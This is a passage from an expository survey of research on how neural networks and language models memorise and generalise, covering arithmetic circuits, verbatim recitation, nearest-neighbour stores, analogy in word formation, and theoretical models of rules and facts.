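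The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the generalisation circuit lay largely inside the memorisation circuit. For addition, this is only weak evidence that the two work together, because the memorisation circuit took up such a large share of the model's connections that almost any other circuit would lie mostly inside it.

A more direct test is to remove something that general reasoning needs and see whether memorised answers suffer. The researchers did this with the intermediate person in the two-step questions. They trained a probe to recognise this person from the internal state h. If the probe relies on a direction w, scaled to length 1, the following step removes everything that h contains along that direction:

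h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Du and colleagues repeated this until a new probe could identify the intermediate person less than 10% of the time. They then let the model continue from the altered state.

The memorised answers became much less likely, especially after removal at layer 2, even though a model could in principle store a wrong answer to the question about Adam without working out that his mentor is Drew. The removal harmed correct answers on unseen questions even more.

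This is the paper's best evidence that memorisation depends on a general mechanism, but the dependence may be limited. In the data, 400 combinations of a first person and a relation lead to only 20 intermediate people, so knowing the intermediate person is Drew narrows the possibilities from 400 to about 20. The model may use "Drew" as one of several clues to which question it was asked, without reasoning from Drew to the wrong answer.

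Another experiment suggests that the model uses several clues to recall a memorised answer. Du and colleagues disabled the attention heads that read particular parts of the input. In the addition model, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged correct addition and did less harm to memorised answers. Disabling those that read the hundreds digits harmed memorised answers about as much but affected addition only mildly. If the model found each memorised answer by a single look-up, with the whole question as the key, blocking any important part of the question should make the look-up fail. The memory seems to be spread over many parts of the input, as in the earlier calculation where a model recalls an item if any of several cues survives.

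Du and colleagues suggest that when a perturbation does disrupt a memory, the model gives the answer it has calculated instead. A sensitivity test would detect this for planted errors, because the answer would change from 7143 to the true sum. But a model may also have memorised the right answer to a problem it can solve. If a perturbation disrupted that memory, the model would calculate the same answer, and the test would show no drop in performance.

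### Arithmetic from rules of thumb

Du and colleagues build their proposed mechanism for addition on a study of larger models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and three other open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to produce the right answers.

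Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. It cannot pick out the right answer, 158, on its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron favours results ending in 8 and a third favours results between 140 and 165. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest total score.

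Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons by the kind of pattern each responds to, then switched off one kind at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. The heuristics may not be the whole mechanism, since Goodfire later described a more unified addition module in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

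Nikankin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation, but in their conclusion they describe the heuristics as memorised rules. The ambiguity arises because a heuristic resembles a template. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 has fixed parts (the minus and equals signs), slots for two numbers, and a coverage of all subtractions with a result in that range. But it has no output rule that determines the answer, since it favours 31 numbers at once. It also probably doesn't depend on any particular training item, because a model could learn it from many different subtractions. Removing 226 − 68 and its near copies from the training data would be unlikely to change it. In the broad sense used here, the heuristic is therefore closer to generalisation than to memorisation.

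Du and colleagues found similar neurons in their addition model and compared them before and after it memorised the planted errors. One error gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorisation, the most influential neuron for this item was active for sums between 2000 and 4000 and between 7000 and 9000. Afterwards it kept roughly the same pattern, but its activity for 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. This weakened the support for the true answer enough for the model to output the wrong one.

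Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, because the neuron follows a general rule with an exception for one item. It is nearly the opposite of a template, which extends stored content to new inputs. To check that the exceptions store the memorised answers, the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on the same sums before memorisation. The model lost most of its memorised answers, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed.

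### Recitation of ordinary text

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the text that language models usually memorise. The main models had only four or eight layers, and at most 10% of the training answers in any experiment were wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at some higher level of noise. A wrong sum also contradicts the rule the model is learning, whereas a speech or a licence notice follows the rules of English. Ghosal and colleagues point out that models memorise label noise in a distinct phase of training, which was not the case for the ordinary stories in their own experiment.

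The memory also seems to be located in different layers. The planted errors emerged in the later layers, whereas Eichin and colleagues found that memorising text involved the lower layers most. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the early layers of a language model establish a memorised sequence and the later ones mainly turn it into output.

In an earlier study of ordinary text, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models. They gave a control model only the original data and a treatment model the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, so any difference between the two models on these passages was due to the insertions.

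Models from later in training, which predict text better, memorised longer stretches of the passages. With one exception, the models also memorised the passages better than shuffled versions with the tokens in random order. If a model only needed a unique opening to recall a text, the shuffled versions should have been easier to memorise, because their openings are more unusual. The control model, which had not seen the passages, could predict about 25% of the memorised tokens. Models therefore seem to use their knowledge of the language when they memorise a text.

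Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a post about the same research, shows how this might work with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. A model continues the description of the Dursleys as "perfectly normal" with "thank you very much". Its choice of "thank" depends on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". The model may have memorised the unexpected "thank" and filled in the rest from general knowledge of English.

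The model still recited the passage when the prompt described a family called Slytherin at number twenty-one. It behaved as if the name and the house number were slots. However, "Slytherin" also comes from the Harry Potter books, so the substitution may only work with names from that world.

Templates also explain many cases in which a model seems to have memorised a rare text. Huang, Yang and Potts found that 94% of the passages memorised by Pythia 6.9B occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read the remaining 6% and classified 54% of them as templated text, where the prompt usually supplies the part that varies. Another 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases. For some of these passages, a search for exact copies had missed variants in the training data. For others, as with the medical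 abbreviations described earlier, an older checkpoint could already produce the passage.

### Borrowing states from a model that has memorised

To find out how much of the machinery is shared, Huang, Yang and Potts gave the same prompt to both models and copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model. They compared three conditions for each component, such as the feed-forward part of a layer. In the first, they copied only the states that come before the component. In the second, they also copied its input and let the control model's own weights process it. In the third, they copied its output as well. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of cases in which the control model then produces the next memorised token, the control model's own weights can supply this share of the component's effect:

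R = (p₂ − p₁) / (p₃ − p₁)

If the three values were 10%, 28% and 40%, for example, R would be 18/30, or 60%. R was above 50% for most components, even though the control model had never trained on the passages. The researchers had already excluded the tokens that the control model could predict unaided. R was only about 30% for a few components in the lower layers, so these probably store more of the memorised content.

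This is good evidence of shared processing, but only for single tokens in a model with 160 million weights. Copying the states almost never made the control model produce four memorised tokens in a row.

Huang, Yang and Potts also tested three methods for removing memorised passages from GPT-Neo 125M. After the removal, starting the prompt at a different point or replacing a word with a similar one recovered another 10 to 15 tokens of the passage on average. With two of the methods, these changes raised the share of passages that the model could still recite in full from 22% to 56%. The figures use the best result from about 1,000 altered prompts per passage, so they show that the passages were still in the model but don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

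### Shared neurons and separate directions

Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that removing memorised text without harming a model's general abilities will be very difficult. Yet Merullo and colleagues used an edit based on loss curvature to remove most recitation while leaving logical reasoning almost intact. The two findings are compatible because the same neurons can carry memorised and general content in different directions.

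Suppose a model uses the same two neurons for a general skill and for recalling one memorised item. The skill adds 5 to each neuron's activity, while the memory adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second, giving activities of 7 and 3. Switching off either neuron damages both the skill and the memory. But the average of the two activities is 5, which is the skill's contribution, and half their difference is 2, which is the memory's. Removing the component along the direction (1, −1) leaves both activities at 5, which erases the memory without harming the skill.

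Liu and Lu found something similar in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each neuron has one weight for every number i from 0 to 112. In networks that had learned the rule, these weights contained a wave of the form

λ cos(2πωi/113 + φ)

where λ is the height of the wave, ω its frequency and φ its starting position. Waves suit this task because the remainders also repeat every 113 steps. If a neuron squares the sum of a wave for a and a wave for b, the result includes a wave that depends only on a + b. The networks in the study mostly used a different function instead of squaring, but they learned nearly the same solution.

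Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the rule was present in the weights. Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in each neuron and deleted the rest, and accuracy on unseen sums became nearly perfect. The deleted part, run alone, mostly reproduced the wrong answers. Keeping some neurons whole and deleting others helped much less. In wide networks, the neurons chosen for generalisation did not overlap with those chosen for memorisation, but the rule was spread across the whole network and mixed with noise within individual neurons.

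This separation works only because Liu and Lu knew what form the rule takes, and no one knows what form the equivalent rules take for English. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites evidence from Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations can separate prompts that require reasoning from prompts that require factual recall. But that direction does not isolate the content of any particular memory.

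The directions for a memory and a skill can also overlap. In the example with two neurons, suppose the memory adds 4 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so their activities are 9 and 5. Removing the memory's direction sets the first neuron to zero, which also removes half of the skill's contribution. Ghosal and colleagues' proof for a simplified network suggests that training favours this kind of overlap for natural text.

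A memorised answer can depend on a general skill that works without it. Deleting the skill would then also destroy the memorised answer, but deleting the answer could leave the skill intact. For example, when Du and colleagues restored the earlier activity of the addition model's neurons, the model lost the planted errors but could still add.

None of these experiments shows whether the same is true of a stored template. The planted errors were random, so each was an isolated exception. Researchers could instead plant errors that follow a local pattern, for example by adding 1,000 to the answer whenever the first number begins with 30. If the model made the same error on new sums of this kind, it would have learned a pattern that extends beyond the training items. Researchers could then test whether the true sum was still readable inside the model, and whether they could remove the pattern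 without harming ordinary addition.

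## Generalising from stored examples

In the experiments with planted errors, each memorised answer was an exception that applied to a single item. But a stored example can also supply the answer to a new input, if the system can detect that the two are similar. In some such systems, memorising and generalising are the same process.

The nearest-neighbour predictor is the simplest method that generalises from stored examples. It trains by storing every example with its answer. For a new input, it measures the distance to each stored example and returns the answer of the closest one. It recalls its training data perfectly and can also be right about inputs it has never received. Each of those answers depends on a particular training item, because deleting the closest example could change the answer. The predictor generalises well only if inputs that are close by its measure of distance tend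 to have similar answers.

### A language model with a store of examples

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a nearest-neighbour predictor to an ordinary language model. They ran the trained model over a body of text and, for every token, stored two things: the model's internal representation of the preceding context, and the token itself. To predict the next token in a new text, the system finds the stored contexts whose representations are closest to the new one. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight e^(−d), and

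p_store(y) = (total weight of neighbours followed by y) / (total weight of all neighbours)

The system then mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ × p_store(y) + (1 − λ) × p_model(y)

Suppose the store holds only three contexts and the new text is "The author of Hard Times is". The distances here are invented.

| Stored context | Next token | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
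| "Hard Times is a novel by" | Dickens | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| "The writer of Hard Times was" | Dickens | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| "The author of Emma is" | Austen | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The weights add up to 1.20, so the store gives "Dickens" a probability of 0.98/1.20, or about 82%, and "Austen" about 18%. If the language model alone gives "Dickens" 20% and "Austen" 10%, and λ is 0.25, the final probabilities are 35% and 12%. Without the two contexts about *Hard Times*, the store would give "Austen" 100%, and the final probabilities would be 15% for "Dickens" and 32.5% for "Austen".

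The *Emma* context shares more words with the new text than "Hard Times is a novel by" does, but it is further away because distance is measured between the model's representations, not the words. Khandelwal and colleagues found that comparing representations helped much more than matching words. On a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, the store lowered the model's perplexity on unseen text from 18.65 to 16.12, while mixing in a model that matches short runs of words lowered it by only about 0.2.

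The store held only text the model had already trained on, so the improvement came from keeping the examples available, not from new information. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion had 15.17. Giving the first model a store of those 3 billion tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73 without further training.

These results are from 2019 and provide little evidence of how much a store would help a current model. They do show that one process can both memorise and generalise, with the store supplying the memory and the learned distance determining how widely each stored example applies. Some of the gain is recall, though. The store helped most with rare patterns, which Khandelwal and colleagues say include names, facts and near-duplicates of training sentences.

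### Rules and examples in the English past tense

An ordinary language model has no separate store of examples, so it is harder to tell whether it generalises from examples or has learned rules. Linguists and psychologists argued about the same question in the 1980s, using the English past tense as a test case. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to convert the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense. The network contained neither a rule for adding "-ed" nor a list of irregular verbs. The same connections produced both "walked" and "went", and for a time the network made errors such as "comed", as children do.

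Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that these errors came from an abrupt change in the training verbs, from a few mostly irregular ones to hundreds of mostly regular ones. They also pointed to bizarre outputs, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". In the dual-mechanism account that Pinker later defended, people form regular past tenses with a rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory.

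Both accounts predict "walked", so regular verbs can't settle the dispute. Verbs with competing patterns are more informative. People often judge "splang" to be the past tense of the invented verb "spling", although "-ed" is far more common in English. A system that compares "spling" with "sing" and "ring" would produce "splang", but a general rule for adding "-ed" would not.

### New nouns from invented adjectives

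In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to test GPT-J on English nouns formed from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (availability), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two.

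The researchers fitted two older cognitive models to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training data. The preprint of the same title by Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) explains how each model works. The rule model merges similar word pairs into increasingly abstract rules, then applies the most accurate rule that fits a new adjective. The example model stores every pair and chooses the ending whose adjectives have the highest total similarity to the new one, much as the nearest-neighbour store adds up weights. Each model had two versions, one that counted every word once and one that counted every occurrence, which gave frequent words more influence.

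The test used 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings. Neither the adjectives nor their two possible nouns occurred in the training data. For each adjective, the researchers used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two nouns. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each cognitive model's choice matched GPT-J's.

| Adjective ending | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, words counted once | Examples, every occurrence |
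|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

For the regular endings, all the models gave the same answers. For the variable endings, the example model that counted every occurrence came closest to GPT-J. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why. The rule model adds "-ity", following its most reliable rule for words ending in "-tive". That rule resembles a template, with a fixed ending and a slot for the rest of the word. But "pepulative" resembles "manipulative", and the training data contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The example model that counts occurrences therefore chooses "-ness", as GPT-J did.

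The advantage is clear for "-ous" but not for "-ive", where the gap between the example model and the better rule model could be due to chance. When the example model counted each word once, it did worse than either rule model. The result therefore favours one particular example model, and even that model's predictions differed from GPT-J's on about three in ten of the variable words.

Hofmann and colleagues then looked for signs of memory in the regular classes. They argue that if a rule produced nouns such as "selfishness", the model would not need to store them, and their frequency in the training data should not matter. They took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the data and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. For every adjective ending and every prompt, the preference was stronger for nouns with more than 100 occurrences than for those with 10 or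 fewer. Frequency also mattered more for endings with more competition between "-ity" and "-ness", as one would expect if GPT-J relied on similar words when its memory of a particular noun was weak.

This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual regular nouns, which contradicts dual-mechanism theories, but weaker evidence about how the model forms new ones. Training rewards a language model for giving frequent words a higher probability, so even a model that had learned a perfect rule for "-ish" would probably show an effect of frequency. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rules. The results for the variable endings are evidence against this, but for the regular endings both accounts predict the same new nouns. The study therefore makes it unlikely that rules of the kind tested explain all of GPT-J's choices, though they may still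 explain some.

GPT-J also differed from people in its sensitivity to word frequency. The example model best matched the choices of 22 English speakers when it counted each word once. GPT-J agreed with the speakers on 63.2% of the "-ive" adjectives and 50.3% of the "-ous" ones, while GPT-4, a later model, agreed on only 44.0% and 40.0%. People seem to rely on how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these language models are influenced by how often each word occurs, so a few heavily repeated words can determine how a model treats words it has never seen.

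If GPT-J does work by analogy, the study is also a hard case for sensitivity tests. Replacing a familiar adjective with an invented one is a thorough form of renaming, yet a model could pass such a test by drawing on examples it had memorised.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Vitaly Feldman (2020) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data, a learner must memorise some individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases.

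The argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning that there are many kinds of case, most of them rare, and the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the total. A learner will then see many kinds exactly once. It does not know beforehand how common each kind is, so a single example may come from an uncommon kind that will turn up again or from a freak case that never will. Feldman also assumes that the learner is judged on new cases from the same source. For fitting an example to count as memorising it, the rest of the data must not reveal the answer. Under these assumptions,

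expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of examples seen once that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it occurred exactly once in the training data.

Suppose a learner has to name the birds in photographs and receives 1,000 labelled examples. Each of 500 uncommon species appears in 1 of every 1,000 photographs, so together they account for half of all photographs. Another 10% consists of 100,000 kinds of freak case, such as strangely damaged pictures, each of which appears once in a million photographs. Common species make up the remaining 40%.

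The chance that a given uncommon species appears exactly once in the training data is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, so the learner will see about 184 of these species once. It will also see about 100 of the freak cases once. The average frequency of the kinds behind these 284 examples is

τ = (184 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.000001) / 284 ≈ 0.00065

If the learner ignores all 284 examples and always gets such cases wrong, its error on new photographs rises by 284 × 0.00065, or about 18 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the 184 uncommon species. Ignoring just the freak cases would raise the error by only 0.01 points, but the learner can't tell which ones they are, so it has to memorise them too to get the benefit of the useful examples.

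These examples would score high on counterfactual memorisation, since the learner gets each one right only if it was in the training data. Generalisation requires memorisation in this setting, but the argument depends heavily on its assumptions. If the uncommon species made up 1% of photographs instead of half, ignoring them would lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If many rare cases share a pattern, as licence notices with rare owners do, the learner can get a new one right without having memorised any particular one. Feldman's result also concerns the answer attached to an example, so it does not imply that a language model must be able to reproduce the whole text.

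*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a post surveying this research, describes a different benefit of memorising unusual cases. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, so fitting them with the same general pattern might distort that pattern. Storing penguins as an exception leaves the pattern intact for other birds.

### Learning a rule and arbitrary facts together

A model can only benefit from storing exceptions in this way if they don't damage the rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* works out mathematically when that is possible. Each training input x is a list of d random numbers, and its label is either +1 or −1. For most inputs, the label follows a rule:

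label = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

For example, if w = (1, 2) and x = (3, −1), the sum is 1 and the label is +1. A coin toss decides the labels of the remaining share ε of the inputs. The paper calls these inputs facts because their labels can only be memorised. The learner doesn't know which inputs are facts, and it has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the labels of the facts.

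A learner cannot distinguish the facts from label noise, and much earlier theory treats them as noise. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels and still performs well on new data. The usual explanation is that each memorised label affects predictions only for inputs very close to it. The Rules-and-Facts model differs because forgetting a fact also counts as an error.

The main results concern kernel regression, which has much in common with nearest-neighbour prediction. It compares a new input with every training example and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned coefficient c:

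f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. For this problem, the researchers show that a large family of similarity functions behaves like

K = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01 in size. The squared term is then only 0.0001 × b, but it equals b when the model compares a training example with itself. It therefore gives each example a store of its own that barely affects other inputs. The linear term combines weak similarities across the whole training set, and this is how the model learns the rule.

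With b = 0, the model is purely linear and can't do well on both tasks. With any b above zero, it can recall every fact, provided that the penalty on large coefficients (λ) is close to zero. The cost to the rule depends on the balance between b and a. If the model trains on squared error, the best balance is

b / a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At the best balance, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as this method can with any penalty. If b is smaller, the model needs a larger penalty to match that accuracy, which makes it forget some facts. If b is larger, it recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

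In one case with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel method's error on new inputs is 20.84% at the best balance. The lowest possible error for any learner, including one that ignores the facts, is 20.08%, so remembering the facts perfectly adds little error here. The relative difference grows with more data, however. Multiplying a large training set by 100 would cut the kernel method's error by a factor of about 10 and the lowest possible error by a factor of about 100. Nobody knows whether a neural network can match the faster rate while also remembering the facts.

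These results show that memorisation and generalisation can coexist in one set of coefficients, but not that either helps the other. In Feldman's argument, memorising an example is useful because the same kind of case may recur, whereas memorising a coin toss doesn't help with any new input. The exact results depend on random inputs in very high dimensions, a linear rule and a fixed similarity function. With hinge loss, another common measure of training error, the best settings for learning the rule and for memorising the facts no longer match exactly.

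An experiment with real pictures relaxes some of these conditions. The researchers trained image networks to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 pictures of cars random labels. They then froze each network's internal representation of the pictures and refitted only the last step, with different penalties. With an untrained two-layer network, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Training the two-layer network reduced this conflict. In a trained four-layer network it disappeared, since the best setting for cats and dogs also got every car label right. But cars look nothing like cats or dogs, which probably makes their labels easier to store separately. In the mathematical model, by contrast, facts and rule-following examples come from the same distribution.

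### Making facts learned by rote usable

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether a language model can memorise facts in a fixed, meaningless form and later use them to answer ordinary questions. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. In the first phase, the model learned strings like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is an artificial token. In the second phase, it trained on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The researchers then asked about the other pairs and reworded the questions.

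The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model. After 20 passes over the strings, the model could complete the strings but gave the right name for only 36% of ordinary questions. One pass over 50 facts per relation, all with the same wording, raised this to 76% on questions with new wording. Using two wordings instead of one raised it to 93%. The model also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was entirely in English. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, improved similarly.

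The accuracy measure is lenient, because it counts an answer as correct if the name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The success is less complete when measured by the probability the model assigns to the right name. For pairs left out of the second phase, this probability rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the wording matched the training question, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wording.

Because the names are invented, the model cannot have worked out from other facts that Angela Becker's mother is Lisa Medina. It had to memorise the pair, but it generalised across different ways of asking about it. Earlier training had already taught it what "mother" means, so the second phase only had to connect that meaning to [X]. Consistent with this, the model's internal representation of [X] became more similar to those of relevant questions (from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction),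 while its similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50.

More thorough memorisation led to better generalisation. For facts about book authors, the researchers stopped the first phase after different numbers of passes, then ran the same second phase on each version, using 50 facts and one wording.

| Passes in the first phase | Strings completed correctly | Questions with new wording answered correctly | Average probability of the right name, new wording |
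|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

The probability kept rising after the model could already complete every string, so repetition was still useful even when it might look like pure overfitting. With 10 or 20 passes, one fact and one question in the second phase were enough for about 75% accuracy on new wordings. Without [X], however, memorising the pairs of names did not lead to generalisation, so the model needed a consistent marker for the relation as well as the names.

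In this experiment, the model generalises after it memorises, as in grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues described. The order alone does not show that the memorised items helped. Wu and colleagues have better evidence that they did, because they varied the amount of memorisation and kept the second phase the same. Here, answering the new questions requires the stored facts.

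The model can also generalise falsely from the same stored pairs. After it had memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children, the researchers trained it on the claim that, in 50 of those pairs, one person was abusing the other. The model extended the claim to the remaining 50 pairs and still answered the original questions correctly.

The model was much less able to reason with the facts it had learned by rote. After training on some reversed questions, which ask for the child of a given mother, it answered 26% of the others correctly. On questions that combined two facts, its accuracy was 14% when the first phase lasted 0, 5, 10 or 15 passes, and 36% when it lasted 20. A single jump at the last setting is weak evidence that deeper memorisation improves reasoning. When the prompt contained both facts, the model answered 95% of these questions correctly, so it mainly struggled to combine facts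 that it had to recall from its weights.

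## Whether memorisation and generalisation are separate categories

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, each answer about an invented mother depends on one memorised pair of names, but it also correctly answers a question the model had never received. This counts against the idea that memorisation and generalisation are separate categories. Templates let us state the argument exactly.

### The argument from templates

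1. A model has memorised an output if the output depends on particular training items.
2. A response generalises if it is right on inputs that were not in the training data.
3. Some outputs that come from templates meet both conditions.
4. Therefore a memorised output can also generalise, and the two categories are not exclusive.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants memorisation and generalisation to be exclusive categories has to change a definition or deny that any output meets both definitions. Two cases help test the premises. In the first, a model writes an MIT licence header for "2031 Ada Okafor", a combination of year and name that never occurred in training. In the second, the model correctly answers 220 when asked how many committees of 3 a club of 12 people can form, and its training data contained the problem only with other numbers.

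The definition works better if "particular training items" means a group of near copies rather than a single document. Removing any one notice changes little, so on the single-document reading the model would not have memorised the licence, which is hard to accept for a text it prints word for word. Without any MIT notices, though, it could not produce the grant of permission. The group has to be limited to near copies of the output because the model also could not write the header without having trained on English, and nobody would conclude that it had memorised English. The rest of the training data must also not be enough to produce the output.

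The definition would count the answer to the committee problem as memorised if a model retrained without any committee problems no longer answered 220. This may be too harsh. A student could learn combinations entirely from committee problems and then apply them to hands of cards. Most teachers would say that the student had understood the method, even though the knowledge depends on a narrow set of examples. This difficulty doesn't arise for the licence header, because no understanding of law would let a model work out its exact wording.

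Both responses are right on new inputs, assuming that Okafor did release her program under the MIT licence. Ignoring irrelevant details is a large part of ordinary generalisation. For example, an image classifier that recognises cats against any background has learned to ignore the background. A definition of generalisation that excluded the header as only trivially new, because the model can ignore the name, would exclude the classifier too.

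It is harder to show with a template that a real model meets both conditions. Shilov and colleagues, for example, did not test new words in the slots. But the conclusion needs only one output that meets both conditions, which need not come from a template. The invented mothers and children provide one, and Feldman's rare cases, which a learner has to memorise, provide another in theory.

### Three ways to keep the categories exclusive

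One reply is to reserve "memorised" for content with narrow coverage. On this view, a model that can continue a poem only from the right opening has memorised it, whereas content that works for millions of owners has become general. This makes the categories mutually exclusive and fits what sensitivity tests measure. But it conflicts with ordinary usage, in which a person who sings "Happy Birthday" with a name they have never sung before still knows the song by heart.

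The reply also requires a way to measure coverage, and counting inputs ranks templates in the wrong order. With 50 possible years and a million names, the licence template covers 50 million headers. The committee template, with numbers up to 20 and 100 kinds of people, covers only 21,000 problems, yet it seems more general. Its answers vary with the numbers, while the licence's grant of permission is always the same. A better measure would have to account for how the output changes as well as how many inputs the template accepts. Even then, a model that copied a protected text with one changed name might no longer count as having memorised it.

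Another reply divides the template into parts. The model has memorised the grant of permission and separately has a general rule that accepts any owner. Nothing is both memorised and general, and the header only seems to be both because it combines the two. This description is more informative because it identifies which words come from stored text. The information-based split by Morris and colleagues similarly divides the bits of one output between memorisation and generalisation.

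The division works less well for the committee problem, where the answer depends mostly on the output rule. That rule may be a general understanding of combinations, a recipe tied to committees, or a stored table of answers, so we still have to ask whether the rule itself is memorised or general. The reply also classifies the parts of an output, while the original question was about the whole. Even if every part of the header belongs to one category, the header as a whole still depends on training texts and is still right for a new owner. And being able to describe two parts doesn't guarantee that the model stores them separately, as the attempts to remove memorised stories from a model's weights showed.

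The third reply is to apply both terms only relative to a stated range of inputs. The licence template generalises over owners but not over licence terms, and the committee template generalises over numbers but not over added conditions. For any range, a model that is right on its training items either succeeds on the rest of the range or fails on it. If "memorised" means that it fails on the rest, the categories can't overlap.

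This is the most useful of the replies for someone designing a test, because they have to specify which inputs matter. But it makes memorisation another word for limited generalisation. A model that has learned a technique weakly, and fails on harder examples, would count as having memorised the easy ones even if it had never seen them. The definition also leaves out the causal role of the training data, which people usually want to know about when they suspect a leaked benchmark or a copied book.

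### A difference that a test can detect

Many experimenters assume that a good enough test can distinguish memorisation from generalisation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) states the aim of separating them in its title. Djiré and colleagues present the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis as a framework for distinguishing the two.

Their formal definition of generalisation doesn't support such a distinction. A generalising model, they write, computes the expected value over the distribution it has learned:

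f(x) = E[y], with y drawn from p(y | x)

A model that has memorised a poem also fits this formula, if we set aside the question of what the average of several texts would be. The model has learned a distribution that gives nearly all the probability to the poem's next line, so that line is the expected output.

The view is more convincing when researchers control which answers a rule can predict. For image classifiers trained on some random labels, Merullo and colleagues call the distinction "stark and exhaustive", because a label is either random, and so memorised, or inferred from what the model has learned. Even here, a model may label an unusual picture correctly only because that picture was in its training data, so a correct label doesn't show that the model inferred it.

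### A spectrum

Djiré and colleagues also describe memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum with an "often blurry" boundary, although they sort their test results by whether sensitivity is high or low. Merullo and colleagues place facts and arithmetic between recitation and reasoning, and add that even logic may rely on rules and axioms remembered from training.

A single scale summarises well how tasks responded to the edit based on loss curvature, but it has two weaknesses as a general account of memorisation and generalisation. First, it would place a licence header, which is both memorised and general, in the middle alongside a poem that a model recites with several mistakes, which is only partly memorised and not general at all. Second, it implies that more memorisation means less generalisation, whereas in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, more thorough memorisation of the name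 pairs improved the answers to new questions.

A scale of coverage avoids both problems. It would rank content by whether it works for one exact prompt, for damaged versions of that prompt, for every owner of a program or for every pair of numbers. Djiré and colleagues suggest something like this when they say heavy duplication produces "locally constrained generalization" around a memorised item. But such a scale measures only how far the content generalises, not how much it depends on particular training items.

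### A gradual change during training

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott describe the boundary as gradual in a different sense. They argue that a model moves smoothly from generalisation to memorisation as it trains. They define memorisation as knowledge of specific data points, such as particular combinations of tokens, and generalisation as knowledge of the process that generated the data.

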